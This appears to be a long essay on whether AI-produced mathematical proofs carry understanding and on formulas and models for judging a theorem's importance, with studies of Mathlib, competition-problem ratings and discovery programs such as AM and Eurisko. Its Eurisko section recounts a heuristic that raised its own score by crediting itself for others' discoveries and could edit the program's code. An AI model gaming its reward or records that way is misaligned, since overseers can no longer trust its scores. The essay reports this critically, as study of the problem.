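Training probably widens the gap between solving a problem and understanding it. The *Leiden Declaration* points out that developers like mathematics because a program can check formal proofs, which gives a model almost unlimited feedback. That feedback rewards a good definition only if it helps the model find a proof. Daniel Litt's observations from the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, are consistent with this. He estimated that the AI entries together had solved six to eight of the ten problems,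 but many correct solutions were so badly written that they were very hard to check. He could usually identify the main ideas in the human solutions, which often introduced useful new objects and terms, whereas he wrote that the models "usually just plow ahead".

Even among people, solving a problem was not a certain sign of understanding. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. The problem was one of the most famous in mathematics, but many mathematicians complained that they learned very little from the proof.

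### Solving problems as a goal in itself

Timothy Gowers agrees with much of the declaration but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, says this is mainly because mathematicians differ in what they want. Some solve problems in order to understand mathematics, and others want to understand mathematics in order to solve problems. He counts himself among a large group whose temperament the declaration seems to call wrong. (He has had free and early access to OpenAI's models, but says the company has never paid him.)

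Whether a correct answer is only a proxy depends on what a mathematician wants from it. For someone who mainly wants to know whether a conjecture is true, the correct answer is the goal itself, and an unreadable proof in Lean provides nearly all of what they want. The same proof is worth much less to someone who wants to know why the conjecture is true. So part of the dispute about AI solutions would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

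Gowers also tells a story that supports the declaration. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes and looking at the differences between successive ones.

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that repeatedly taking differences of consecutive nth powers always leads to a constant row, with every entry equal to n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He got no closer to the theorem, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. People learn from problems they fail to solve, but they may stop trying once a machine has the answer.

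Gowers didn't know that Euler had proved the theorem for cubes more than 200 years earlier, and he learned just as much from working on it. People can still learn by working on a solved problem, but they can't get credit for solving it first. That credit probably matters little to a curious child but a great deal to someone who needs a job.

In an earlier post, *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers imagines a future in which AI systems have solved many problems, formal proofs guarantee that the solutions are correct, and a language model will explain any of them in as much detail as you like. He asks what would be wrong with that future. Mathematicians would lose the pleasure of the struggle, but he finds it hard to argue that everyone else should wait decades for results so that a few people can have that pleasure.

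Gowers's main worry is that mathematical culture could die out. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the subject would take decades. He thinks something similar could happen slowly if people no longer see a reason to spend years becoming experts. His view is therefore close to the declaration's prediction, although he disagrees with its account of what mathematics is for.

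### Whether mathematicians can catch up

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks mathematicians will adapt as they have before. In his half of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, and proofs by computer came later.

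His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof runs to thousands of pages by many authors, more than any one person can fully absorb, yet mathematicians use the theorem all the time. He says a "village of mathematicians" could interpret a machine's proof in the same way, and would have to decide which parts were worth understanding.

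The classification of finite simple groups shows that people can build on a theorem nobody fully understands. Experts announced it in the 1980s but did not complete it until about two decades later. But interest in the area fell afterwards, although plenty of rich questions remained, the number theorist Frank Calegari says, according to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*. Every part of the classification also had a human author whom others could ask about it, and mathematicians may find a machine's proof much harder to divide up among themselves.

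Thurston described a similar decline in his 1994 essay. Early in his career he proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years people were leaving the field and warning students against it, because they thought he was using up its open problems. He didn't think the subject was exhausted. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into giving others the background they needed, and that field grew. If one fast human mathematician can drive people out of a field by explaining too little, the declaration's prediction about AI companies is at least plausible.

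Two recent cases also point that way. Maryna Viazovska, one of the 25 signatories, won her Fields medal for work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers had been translating this work into Lean for years when a company, Math Inc, announced a complete version of 200,000 lines. Bessis reports that the volunteers were angry. The company's version lacked clean, general definitions that other projects could reuse, and nobody would now get much credit for supplying them. In the other case, a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof on an old question about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* reports that Tao was relieved she had published before the problem was "contaminated".

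These cases show that AI companies can take away the reward for slow work, but not yet that anyone has done less of it. Someone could test whether people do less by comparing fields where AI systems have solved the central problem with similar fields where they haven't, and counting how many students and new papers each attracts over the following years.

Calegari expects less damage than the declaration predicts. He thinks the fear of hollowed-out fields is exaggerated, because solving a central problem shows where current knowledge ends but doesn't finish the subject, just as the periodic table didn't finish chemistry. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, an article from The Economist, is more dismissive and compares the medallists' fears to old worries about electronic calculators. That comparison is weak, because people never treated long division as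 a sign of deep insight or a reason to award a professorship.

If the harm comes from lost credit, mathematicians can do something about it, because they decide who gets credit. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but notes that departments count papers and citations. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Bessis likewise describes the rule that only theorems earn credit as a vulnerability, which AI has begun to exploit systematically. After the October release, at least one critic suggested that OpenAI had set out to exploit it by claiming as many open problems as possible. Whether or not OpenAI intended this, the rule had always let people claim credit without explaining anything, though few could solve the problems that way.

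### No new idea, or a new idea nobody has absorbed

The declaration's claim that AI systems solve problems without adding to anyone's understanding could mean two things. The proofs might contain no new ideas, in which case a solved problem no longer indicates good mathematics. Or they might contain new ideas that people haven't absorbed yet, in which case a solved problem would still indicate a good proof, but people wouldn't be benefiting from it. The Economist article in Hindustan Times reports a comparison by Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, who said that dropping someone on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. His comparison is about what people gain from a proof rather than how good the proof is.

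One reason to suspect a lack of ideas is that AI systems' most famous successes have mostly been counterexamples, as Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026). The unit distance result was a counterexample, and so was the first construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations can't imitate well. *When machines do math* (The Indian Express) reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about polynomials. That counterexample is a formula, and anyone can check such a formula with routine algebra without learning why it works. A system might also find one by trying many candidates.

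Gowers doesn't draw that conclusion, and he stresses that the models can also prove difficult statements. He also finds it surprisingly hard to define a counterexample. By Vinogradov's theorem, every odd number above some point N is a sum of three primes. The negation is that no such N exists, so Vinogradov technically found a counterexample to the negation when he proved the theorem. Nobody would describe it that way, because all the work went into the sums of primes and the N came out at the end. Whether a result is called a counterexample depends on where the difficulty lies, and finding one may take as deep an idea as a proof does. The unit distance counterexample needed algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem hadn't thought of using.

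Experts who have studied particular results closely do report new ideas. Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a problem about sets of sums on which Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already published a bound. The model first improved the bound with a routine change to Rajagopal's argument, then replaced an exponential bound with a polynomial one. Rajagopal said he would have been very proud to find the main idea after a week or two, and that as far as he could tell it was "completely original", according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*. Calegari calls the October manuscripts badly written and some of them wrong, but he also found a few outstanding ideas in them.

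Whether an idea is new can depend on how "new" is defined. Bessis believes that the existing literature contains a huge number of unnoticed connections, which he calls the Overhang. A mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred of the millions of papers in a career, while a model can train on nearly all of them. Many AI solutions may therefore combine two things that people already knew separately.

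Human mathematicians have always received credit for combining and connecting existing ideas. Descartes became famous for connecting algebra with geometry. Bessis discovered that the concept he was proudest of was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in a distant field, and he still regards that moment as the high point of his career. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Tristan Buckmaster gave two earlier mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, considerable credit for ideas behind his own result on the Euler equations. If relying on existing ideas meant that a proof contained no new ones, hardly any human proof would contain a new idea.

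### Evidence that would distinguish the two

Later work should eventually show whether a proof contained anything new. Use of the theorem alone does not show this, because once people know that a statement is true, they can derive consequences from it however little insight the proof contains. But if they apply a step from the proof to a different problem, the proof must have contained something useful.

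| Later development | If there was no new idea | If people hadn't absorbed it yet | Examples so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others use the theorem | Likely | Likely | A bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant that assumes OpenAI's zeta result |
| Others use the method | Unlikely | Likely, after a delay | Sawin's improved unit distance bound; extensions of OpenAI's zeta argument |
| Someone simplifies the proof | Only familiar steps remain | An unfamiliar step remains | The nine mathematicians' account of the unit distance proof |
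| Textbooks cover it | They mostly just state the result | They teach the method | Too early |

The unit distance proof does best on these tests. After nine mathematicians had digested it, it still contained a construction that experts on the problem had missed. Sawin could hardly have improved the bound so much without understanding how the argument worked. For this result, both readings of the declaration's claim now look wrong, since the proof contained a new idea and people absorbed it within weeks.

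The zeta result is harder to classify because AI systems helped with some of the follow-up work. When one AI system extends another's argument, that is evidence that the argument contained something useful, but it doesn't show that any person has understood it. Stepanov's method, a human idea, reached Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis by way of two AI systems. Experts said after two weeks that they had learned very little from the Navier-Stokes proof, which could mean that there is little to learn from it or that they needed more time.

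A lack of follow-up work in the first year or so is only weak evidence that a proof contains no new idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI proofs contain a new idea, that others reuse the method within a year in 30% of those cases, and that they appear to reuse it in 2% of the rest. Reuse would raise the chance of a new idea from 50% to 94%, but a year without reuse would lower it only to 42%. An obscure proof may also go unused because nobody has read it, which is probably the case for most of the October manuscripts.

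A solved problem still seems to be a sign of quality for the few results that experts have examined closely. Experts chose those results because they were famous or surprising, so the others may well contain fewer ideas.

The benefit to people is much less clear. Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, wrote in August that language models had probably first become a net gain for his own mathematical understanding that year, but that the effect was still relatively small. Months earlier, Bessis had imagined an AI laboratory proving the Riemann hypothesis in two million lines of Lean. He expected that if mathematicians objected that nobody could understand the proof, the public wouldn't care, since most people can't understand any research mathematics. The proof that Alpöge released in November is more than eight times as long as the one Bessis imagined.

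### Rewarding explanations

Several mathematicians want to reward something closer to understanding than solved problems. Gowers suggests that if one person gets a model to solve an important problem and another explains the solution so that others can learn from it, the second should get most of the credit. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities reward novel and compelling "motivated explanations" much as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. Calegari would have journals assess every paper as if its author had used AI, and ask authors to explain why the result is interesting. He would also have departments give more weight in hiring to breadth, technical skill and a sense of where the subject should go, and less to publication lists.

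These changes would pay people to do the work that the declaration says is disappearing. It is less clear that explanations would measure an AI system better than theorems do. Gowers asks why a later version of ChatGPT shouldn't be able to write the ideal textbook for each reader, and he has no confident answer. If it can, companies will be able to train models to produce explanations that readers rate highly. An explanation can leave readers feeling that they understand a proof when they don't, and there is no equivalent of Lean to catch that. A better check would be whether readers can afterwards solve a related problem that the explanation didn't cover. This takes much longer than collecting ratings, and the problem must be one they couldn't have solved before.

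## Measures of a theorem's importance, compared with mathematicians' choices

A clear explanation of a proof is worth little if hardly anyone cares about the theorem. Mathematicians judge which theorems matter whenever they decide what to prove, publish or teach. An AI system that can produce thousands of theorems would also have to judge which ones matter, and researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring a theorem's importance. Some have also compared these formulas with mathematicians' choices.

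### What importance might be

The number theorist G. H. Hardy tried to describe what makes a theorem important in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He thought that a serious theorem connects significant ideas, and that such ideas need some generality and depth. A general idea turns up in many parts of mathematics. To explain depth, he imagined ideas arranged in layers, with the deeper and usually harder ones further down. His example of a fact with neither quality was that, apart from trivial cases, 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089).

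Tao's *What is good mathematics?* lists 21 kinds of good mathematics and then adds "etc., etc." The list includes solving a major problem, inventing a technique, explaining something well, and producing work that is beautiful, useful or deep. Tao doesn't think there is an obvious way to rank them on one scale.

He also warns against pursuing only one or two of these virtues. A field might keep generalising its results for their own sake, accumulate astounding conjectures that nobody can make progress on, or find ever more elegant proofs of classical theorems without producing anything new. Each of these fields would look productive for a while and then decline. This resembles Goodhart's law, though it involves no formula or machine.

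Some results matter mainly for what they lead to. Ramsey's theorem implies that among any six people, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. It is easy to prove, but it gave its name to a family of theorems showing that complete disorder is impossible. Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which describes the structure of very large networks, began as a step in a long proof and turned out to have a huge number of unexpected applications. Tao concludes that the quality of a result depends partly on how it fits in with other good mathematics, including work that doesn't exist yet, which is hard to predict without hindsight.

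### Four measures and their exceptions

The most obvious measure of a theorem's importance is how many later proofs use it. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, counted such uses in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The second most used item, with 69,580 uses, was the axiom that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classic result in number theory, was not in the top 100. Lean inserts about three quarters of all the links between items automatically, so these counts partly reflect how Lean works.

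Another measure divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement. A high ratio suggests a result that is easy to state but hard to prove, which Tao counts as one form of beauty. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that a routine computation can also have a short statement and a long proof. A statement of the ten-billionth digit of π would score very high. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes would score low, because his proof takes only a few lines.

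Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, propose a measure based on compression. They want a small library of theorems from which many other provable statements follow in a few steps, and they count a new theorem as useful if it improves the library. Joining a hundred known theorems with "and" produces a new theorem, but it doesn't improve the library because its statement is about as long as the hundred statements together.

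Nobody can calculate this for all provable statements. Bengio and Whitammer suggest looking at how a theorem is used, and how often, as a rough substitute. Gangloff uses a simple formula for the *compression gain* of a theorem that u later proofs rely on:

gain = (u − 1) × length of proof − length of statement

Without the theorem, each of the u later proofs would need its own copy of the argument. With it, the library contains the argument once, plus the statement. (If nobody uses the theorem, the first term is zero.)

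The formulas can disagree badly, as three invented theorems show.

| Theorem | Statement length | Proof length | Later uses | Proof/statement ratio | Compression gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient small lemma | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 99,880 |
| Celebrated theorem | 50 | 10,000 | 5 | 200 | 39,950 |
| Long routine computation | 20 | 50,000 | 0 | 2,500 | −20 |

The lemma ranks first on later use and compression gain, and the computation ranks first on the ratio. The celebrated theorem doesn't rank first on any of these three measures.

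Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that the mathematics people value differs from the mass of all valid deductions because nested definitions and lemmas compress it so well. If you expand every definition and lemma in a Mathlib entry until only primitive symbols remain, its length grows exponentially with the number of layers, although the written length stays about the same. The entry that is longest when expanded, at roughly 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, is a technical lemma in algebraic geometry, so a great expanded length is not a reliable sign of importance.

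Aksenov and colleagues compared Mathlib with abstract models of compressible and incompressible mathematics, not with a sample of valid theorems that mathematicians had no interest in. Even if nearly all human mathematics compresses well, much dull mathematics might too.

The remaining option is to ask a language model how important a theorem is. A model can account for things the formulas leave out, such as a problem's history. But the model that Gangloff tested was little better than chance at identifying the definitions that Mathlib's contributors considered the main ones in their files.

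### Predicting what mathematicians single out

Gangloff tested these measures on 237,115 theorems that people had written for Mathlib. He used three records of which theorems mathematicians single out:

- Contributors *marked* 3,205 theorems as main results in the notes at the top of a file.
- Curators *listed* some theorems in one of four lists, which include a well-known list of 100 theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
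- Contributors *named* 1,684 theorems in their descriptions, as in "Fermat's little theorem".

Few theorems appear in more than one record. For each record, Gangloff fitted a weighted sum of features that anyone can compute as soon as a theorem has a proof. These features include the length of the statement, the proof-to-statement ratio, the number of layers of earlier results the theorem depends on, the range of subfields its proof draws on, and how surprising the statement is, as measured by a language model.

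He reports the results as AUROC, the probability that the measure gives a randomly chosen marked theorem a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked theorem from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Measure | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof/statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Layers of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
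| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features known once proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Those features plus the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combined features did better than any single feature and better than the language model, though the comparison with the model is a little unfair because it wasn't given the proofs. When Gangloff gave it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it did about as well as the combined features on marked and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on listed ones. He thinks the model has learned the canon, meaning the results that people teach and survey. The model dates from 2024, and a current one might do better.

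Later use did worst, and adding it to the other features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Li and colleagues found that use inside Mathlib mostly reflects technical convenience, and counting uses would miss a theorem that inspired a new field without appearing in its proofs. The result therefore seems to be weak evidence against the idea that important theorems are the ones that lead to more mathematics.

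A measure with an AUROC of 0.783 can still place many unmarked theorems at the top of its ranking, because only about 1.4% of the theorems are marked. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems were both normally distributed with the same spread, the top 1% by score would contain about one marked theorem for every six unmarked ones. Some of those unmarked theorems may be important too, but AUROC is least informative about the top of the ranking, which is the part a system would use if it kept only the highest-scoring theorems.

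### How far taste is shared

The people who mark, list and name theorems turn out to have similar taste. Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three records together and compared it with weights fitted to each record separately. The shared weights gave AUROCs of 0.758, 0.829 and 0.822, against 0.783, 0.833 and 0.830. He measures the overlap by

share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

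which is 91% for marked theorems, 99% for listed ones and 98% for named ones.

Gangloff gave each subfield its own weights, which allows for possible differences in what algebraists and probabilists value. The predictions got slightly worse, probably because each subfield has less data. Giving separate weights to about 30 subject categories of research papers didn't help either.

Mathematicians have personal tastes, but these have a small effect on the predictions. For about 500 prolific authors, Gangloff looked at which results they stated in their introductions, and estimated how each author's weights differed from the shared weights, separately for each half of the author's papers. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with about 0.01 for two different authors and 0.05 for random papers in the same category.

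The shared weights are close to Hardy's description. Theorems score higher if they rest on many layers of earlier results, a crude version of depth, and if their proofs draw on several subfields, a crude version of generality. In two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, the most celebrated theorems also tend to rest on long chains of earlier results and to have proofs that are long relative to their statements.

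The weights fail on important results that are simple. Many of the named results in Metamath are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which is important but not in the way that a deep theorem is. On named results that don't carry a person's name, Mathlib's shared weights had an AUROC of 0.416, which is worse than guessing.

The features were also much less predictive outside formal libraries. Gangloff tried to predict which results in 20,144 research papers were stated in the introduction. Features of the proofs scored 0.626 and the language model scored 0.669. Ordinary papers leave most of a proof's dependencies unstated, so the most informative features are missing or incomplete.

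### Whether past choices predict later ones

All these comparisons could have benefited from hindsight. A model may have read that a theorem is famous, and contributors may have tidied the library around results they already valued. Gangloff therefore fitted the weights to each earlier version of the four lists and checked how those weights ranked the theorems that curators added later.

| Date of the lists | Theorems added later | AUROC, features | AUROC, language model |
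|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 90 | 0.831 | 0.889 |
| July 2024 | 104 | 0.853 | 0.891 |
| January 2025 | 133 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| July 2025 | 46 | 0.802 | 0.845 |

The features did as well when Gangloff used only theorems whose text had not changed since the earlier date, so later editing doesn't explain their success. But most of the additions were classical results, such as Roth's theorem from the 1950s, which mathematicians had admired for decades before anyone formalised them. Gangloff says this test predicts what curators will do more than where research will go.

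A harder test was to predict which results in a paper other authors would later cite by number, as in "Theorem 3.2". On 4,244 papers, the features scored only 0.569, the language model 0.591 and the two together 0.601. Knowing whether the authors had stated a result in their introduction and whether they had called it a theorem or a lemma gave a higher score, 0.625. Adding the features and the model raised that by 0.025.

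Some of these citations may point to the wrong result, because Gangloff had to infer how each paper numbers its theorems. Such errors don't seem to explain the low scores, since the scores were nearly the same in the 1,128 papers with clear numbering. Authors also cite technical lemmas that they need but don't find interesting. Still, this is the best available test of foresight about research, and the measures passed it only narrowly.

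Memorization doesn't explain the results either. On 1,418 papers posted after the release of the language models, the model was slightly better at predicting what the authors put in their introductions (0.702, up from 0.674), and so were the features (0.590, up from 0.526). Gangloff attributes the improvement to more complete source files. Weights fitted to papers from 2010–2018 worked almost as well on the new papers as weights fitted to the new papers.

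These results suggest that formulas and models can capture stable habits in how mathematicians choose among their own results, but that they predict later research much less well than they predict later additions to a list of classics.

### Ratings of competition problems

Mathematicians also have to choose which problems to work on. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked people and 12 language models how interesting they found competition problems. Sixty-three people with some college mathematics, recruited online, each rated 10 problems for interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. The problems came from American school competitions or were variations on such problems. The researchers also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

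Depending on the model, the models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in the online participants' average ratings from problem to problem. When the participants were split randomly in half, one half's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. However, the sample had only 18 problems, and one was the control question "What is 28 + 13?". Nearly everyone presumably found that question dull, so if the calculation includes it, it could account for a good part of the agreement.

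No single model reproduced the variety of human opinion. If you split the human ratings of a problem randomly in half, you would have to move each rating by 9.5 points on average to turn one half into the other. To turn a model's ratings into the human ones, you would have to move each by an average of 15 to 22 points for most models, and 12.4 points for the closest, Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model. The pooled ratings of four models were as close to the human ratings as the two human halves were to each other.

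People and models also seem to base their ratings on different things. On average, people's own difficulty ratings accounted for about 47% of the variation in their interest ratings. In reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, the figure was at least 90%, so these models come close to treating interest and difficulty as the same thing. Mishra and colleagues also asked how important various features, such as a simple and elegant statement, are in making a problem interesting. The IMO contestants' answers covered the full range from unimportant to very important, while most models gave only one or two different answers to each question, even over 50 attempts.

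Mishra and colleagues then had three models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones and showed the rest to 30 new participants. Models that had agreed more with people about the human-written problems if anything agreed less with them about these (a correlation of −0.45), although this could be due to chance. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with people's, compared with almost 0.9 for the best model on the human-written problems.

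That comparison covered about 11 models, far too few for a precise estimate. By a rough calculation, though, the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.2, so agreement on human-written problems is probably a poor predictor of agreement on machine-written ones. This matters for an AI system that has to choose among its own problems.

### What agreement with experts can certify

Nearly all this evidence comes from ranking results and problems that people wrote and kept. Even an unmarked lemma is in Mathlib because a contributor thought it worth including. An AUROC of 0.83 therefore shows that a score can pick out prominent theorems among those that people wanted, but not that it would reject the worthless statements a machine could produce, such as sums of large numbers.

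A program looking for new theorems might search for statements that maximise a score. Neither Gangloff nor Mishra and colleagues did this. Gangloff came closest when he had a language model write dull variants, such as special cases, weaker versions and routine generalisations, of 1,467 notable theorems. He kept the variants that another model could prove. The task was to pick the original theorem from a group of typically six candidates.

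The features put the original first in 33% of groups, against 21% for guessing, when the trivial variants were included and the features did not use the text before each statement in its file. At first, he had removed the trivial variants and included a feature that measured how surprising a statement was after that text. With this setup, the features put the original first in 62% of groups, against 45% for the language model and 26% for guessing, but most of this success came from the preceding text, which people had written to lead up to the original theorem.

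Even that small advantage did not carry over to new kinds of variant. When Gangloff left special cases out of the training data and removed the features most likely to give away how a variant was made, the original scored higher than the special case in only 16% of pairs. A few of the variants may be as good as the originals, but surely most are not. A system that searched for high scores would come across many such variants and often choose the wrong one.

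It may be possible to inflate a score deliberately by joining three deep theorems from unrelated subfields with "and". The result has many hypotheses, draws on several subfields and rests on many layers of earlier results, all of which raise its score under the shared weights. Bengio and Whitammer's compression measure would give it no credit, so a formula fitted to experts' choices can overrate a theorem that a less accurate formula does not. This flaw does little harm in Mathlib, because people rarely write such theorems.

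A high AUROC also can't show that a measure is a better guide to importance than the experts' judgment. The AUROC is calculated with the experts' records as the correct answers, so a measure that gave low scores to important theorems the experts had missed would get a higher AUROC than one that gave those theorems high scores.

### Whether importance outruns expert judgment

Mathematicians sometimes seem to discover that they misjudged a theorem's importance, which could not happen if importance were only a matter of what experts think now. When Szemerédi proved his regularity lemma, nobody could have known how many subjects would use it. Hardy was proud that number theory had no practical use, but public-key encryption now depends on it. Bengio and Whitammer mention applications as another reason to value a theorem but leave open how to measure them.

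A theorem's later fruitfulness and applications seem to provide a delayed check on experts' first opinion of it, though fruitfulness is not fully independent of that opinion. A theorem that experts admire attracts students and follow-up papers, which make it look fruitful, while an equally promising one may go unread. Mathematicians also judge whether the follow-up work was worth having.

Gangloff holds that importance is relative to a community, its history and its "arbitrary choices". He calls a preference more objective the more widely it is shared, for example in other libraries or by later authors. But everyone he could test belongs to roughly the same mathematical culture, so their agreement might come from what they all learned as students. He thinks nobody can derive an absolute standard from such records.

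A sensible middle position is that once people have settled on a purpose, how well a theorem serves it is a matter of fact, and experts can be wrong about it. Suppose they agree today on 1,000 open questions from many fields. Whether a new theorem helps to answer 50 of them or none does not depend on anyone's opinion of the theorem, although the choice of questions still depends on opinion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that some tasks, such as solving equations, might be "universally interesting", which would make the choice less arbitrary. Someone would still have to decide which equations to include, since most equations, like most theorems, are uninteresting.

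Judging theorems by their applications depends less on mathematical taste, because an algorithm's speed can be measured. But only a small part of pure mathematics has applications, and they can take decades to appear. Public-key encryption, which uses number theory, appeared in the 1970s, more than 30 years after Hardy's book. An AI system that produces thousands of theorems a day would have to choose among them long before their applications were known. Counting how often the system itself reuses a theorem would be much quicker, but it would rank trivial facts, such as that everything equals itself, among the most important in mathematics.

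## Programs that search for interesting mathematics

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that look for interesting mathematics. Each program scores its own ideas and pursues the ones that score highest, which puts optimisation pressure on the score. Most of the output is simple enough that people can read it and judge whether a high score still indicates an interesting idea.

### AM

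AM, a program by Douglas Lenat (1976), looked for new concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics. Lenat gave it about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM used some heuristics to propose tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, and others to rate how interesting the results were. It kept an agenda of tasks, each with a numerical priority, and always worked on the one with the highest priority.

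One of AM's heuristics was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had defined the divisors of a number, this led it to numbers with very few of them. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes, and those with exactly three (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on) are the squares of primes. AM also conjectured that every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way. It checked conjectures against examples and didn't try to prove them.

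Mathematicians had known all this for centuries, but many people were impressed that a program could find it. AM's output became duller the longer it ran. Haase notes in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

Lenat at first blamed the heuristics, which he had written for the concepts AM started with. AM couldn't invent equally good ones for the new subjects it reached. *The Nature of Heuristics* tentatively calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", which would explain why they failed in subjects where AM had no hindsight to draw on.

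In 1984, Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, added another explanation. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new concepts by changing these programs slightly. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal with this rule:

*Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal.*

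If you delete the words about the first items, the rule tests whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a whole number. Short Lisp programs are so close to elementary mathematics that many small changes to them give a meaningful concept. Changes to longer programs mostly give nonsense or something dull.

If Lenat and Brown are right, AM's score may never have been very good. Suppose 90% of good concepts and 20% of dull ones got high scores. When half of all candidates are good, 82% of the high-scoring concepts are good. When only one candidate in a hundred is good, the figure falls to 4%, even though the score separates good concepts from dull ones as well as before. A measure of interest can therefore look reliable because the program rarely produces anything dull.

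Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna doubted that AM had discovered as much as Lenat claimed. They argued in 1984 that his general description of the program didn't match its details, and that the step from lists to numbers relied on a rule that seemed designed for that step. If so, Lenat had put part of the discovery into the program himself. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich accepts that AM did interesting and novel things but calls it a methodological failure, because nobody ran the follow-up experiments that could have shown why it succeeded and why it stopped.

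### Eurisko

To remedy AM's decline, Lenat gave his next program, Eurisko, the ability to invent heuristics as well as concepts. Each heuristic had a numerical worth that rose when the heuristic contributed to valuable discoveries.

Eurisko did well where something outside the program tested its ideas. In 1981 it won a tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design and fight fleets of spaceships. The writer George Johnson says it won easily, with a fleet based on principles it had discovered with some help from Lenat. A bad fleet would have lost battles even if Eurisko's internal scores had rated it highly.

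The scores for heuristics had no such test. According to a story that AI researchers often repeat, one of Eurisko's new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat watched it run to find out why, and saw that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Eurisko's heuristics could modify the program's code, so Lenat reportedly had to prevent them from changing some of it.

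Worth was a reasonable measure for heuristics that could gain it only by being useful, but Eurisko's heuristics could also gain it by editing the records. AlphaEvolve's crowded polygons are the same kind of failure. Lenat caught the problem because one heuristic had a suspiciously high score but seemed to do nothing, and because it was short enough to follow step by step.

### Evolving a measure of interest

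AM's successors in the following decades also relied on hand-written scores. One of them, HR, scored a concept by measures such as how few steps it took to construct and how often later concepts used it. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues instead had language models write the scoring function.

The system built by Tsoukalas and colleagues develops a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems from a small starting set. It makes new definitions with nine rules, such as fixing one variable or negating a condition, and sends its conjectures to an automatic prover. A scoring function decides which concepts to develop. Tsoukalas and colleagues judged each scoring function by how many ideas from a list of known mathematics the system rediscovered in 60 seconds. The list for number theory had 180 definitions, conjectures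 and theorems from an introductory textbook, and another list had 67 ideas about a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. A language model then wrote variations of the best functions, and the process repeated for 64 rounds.

The table gives the average number of rediscoveries per run.

| Scoring function | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
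|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Fewest construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Five of HR's measures combined | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Written by GPT-4o in one go (average of 64) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
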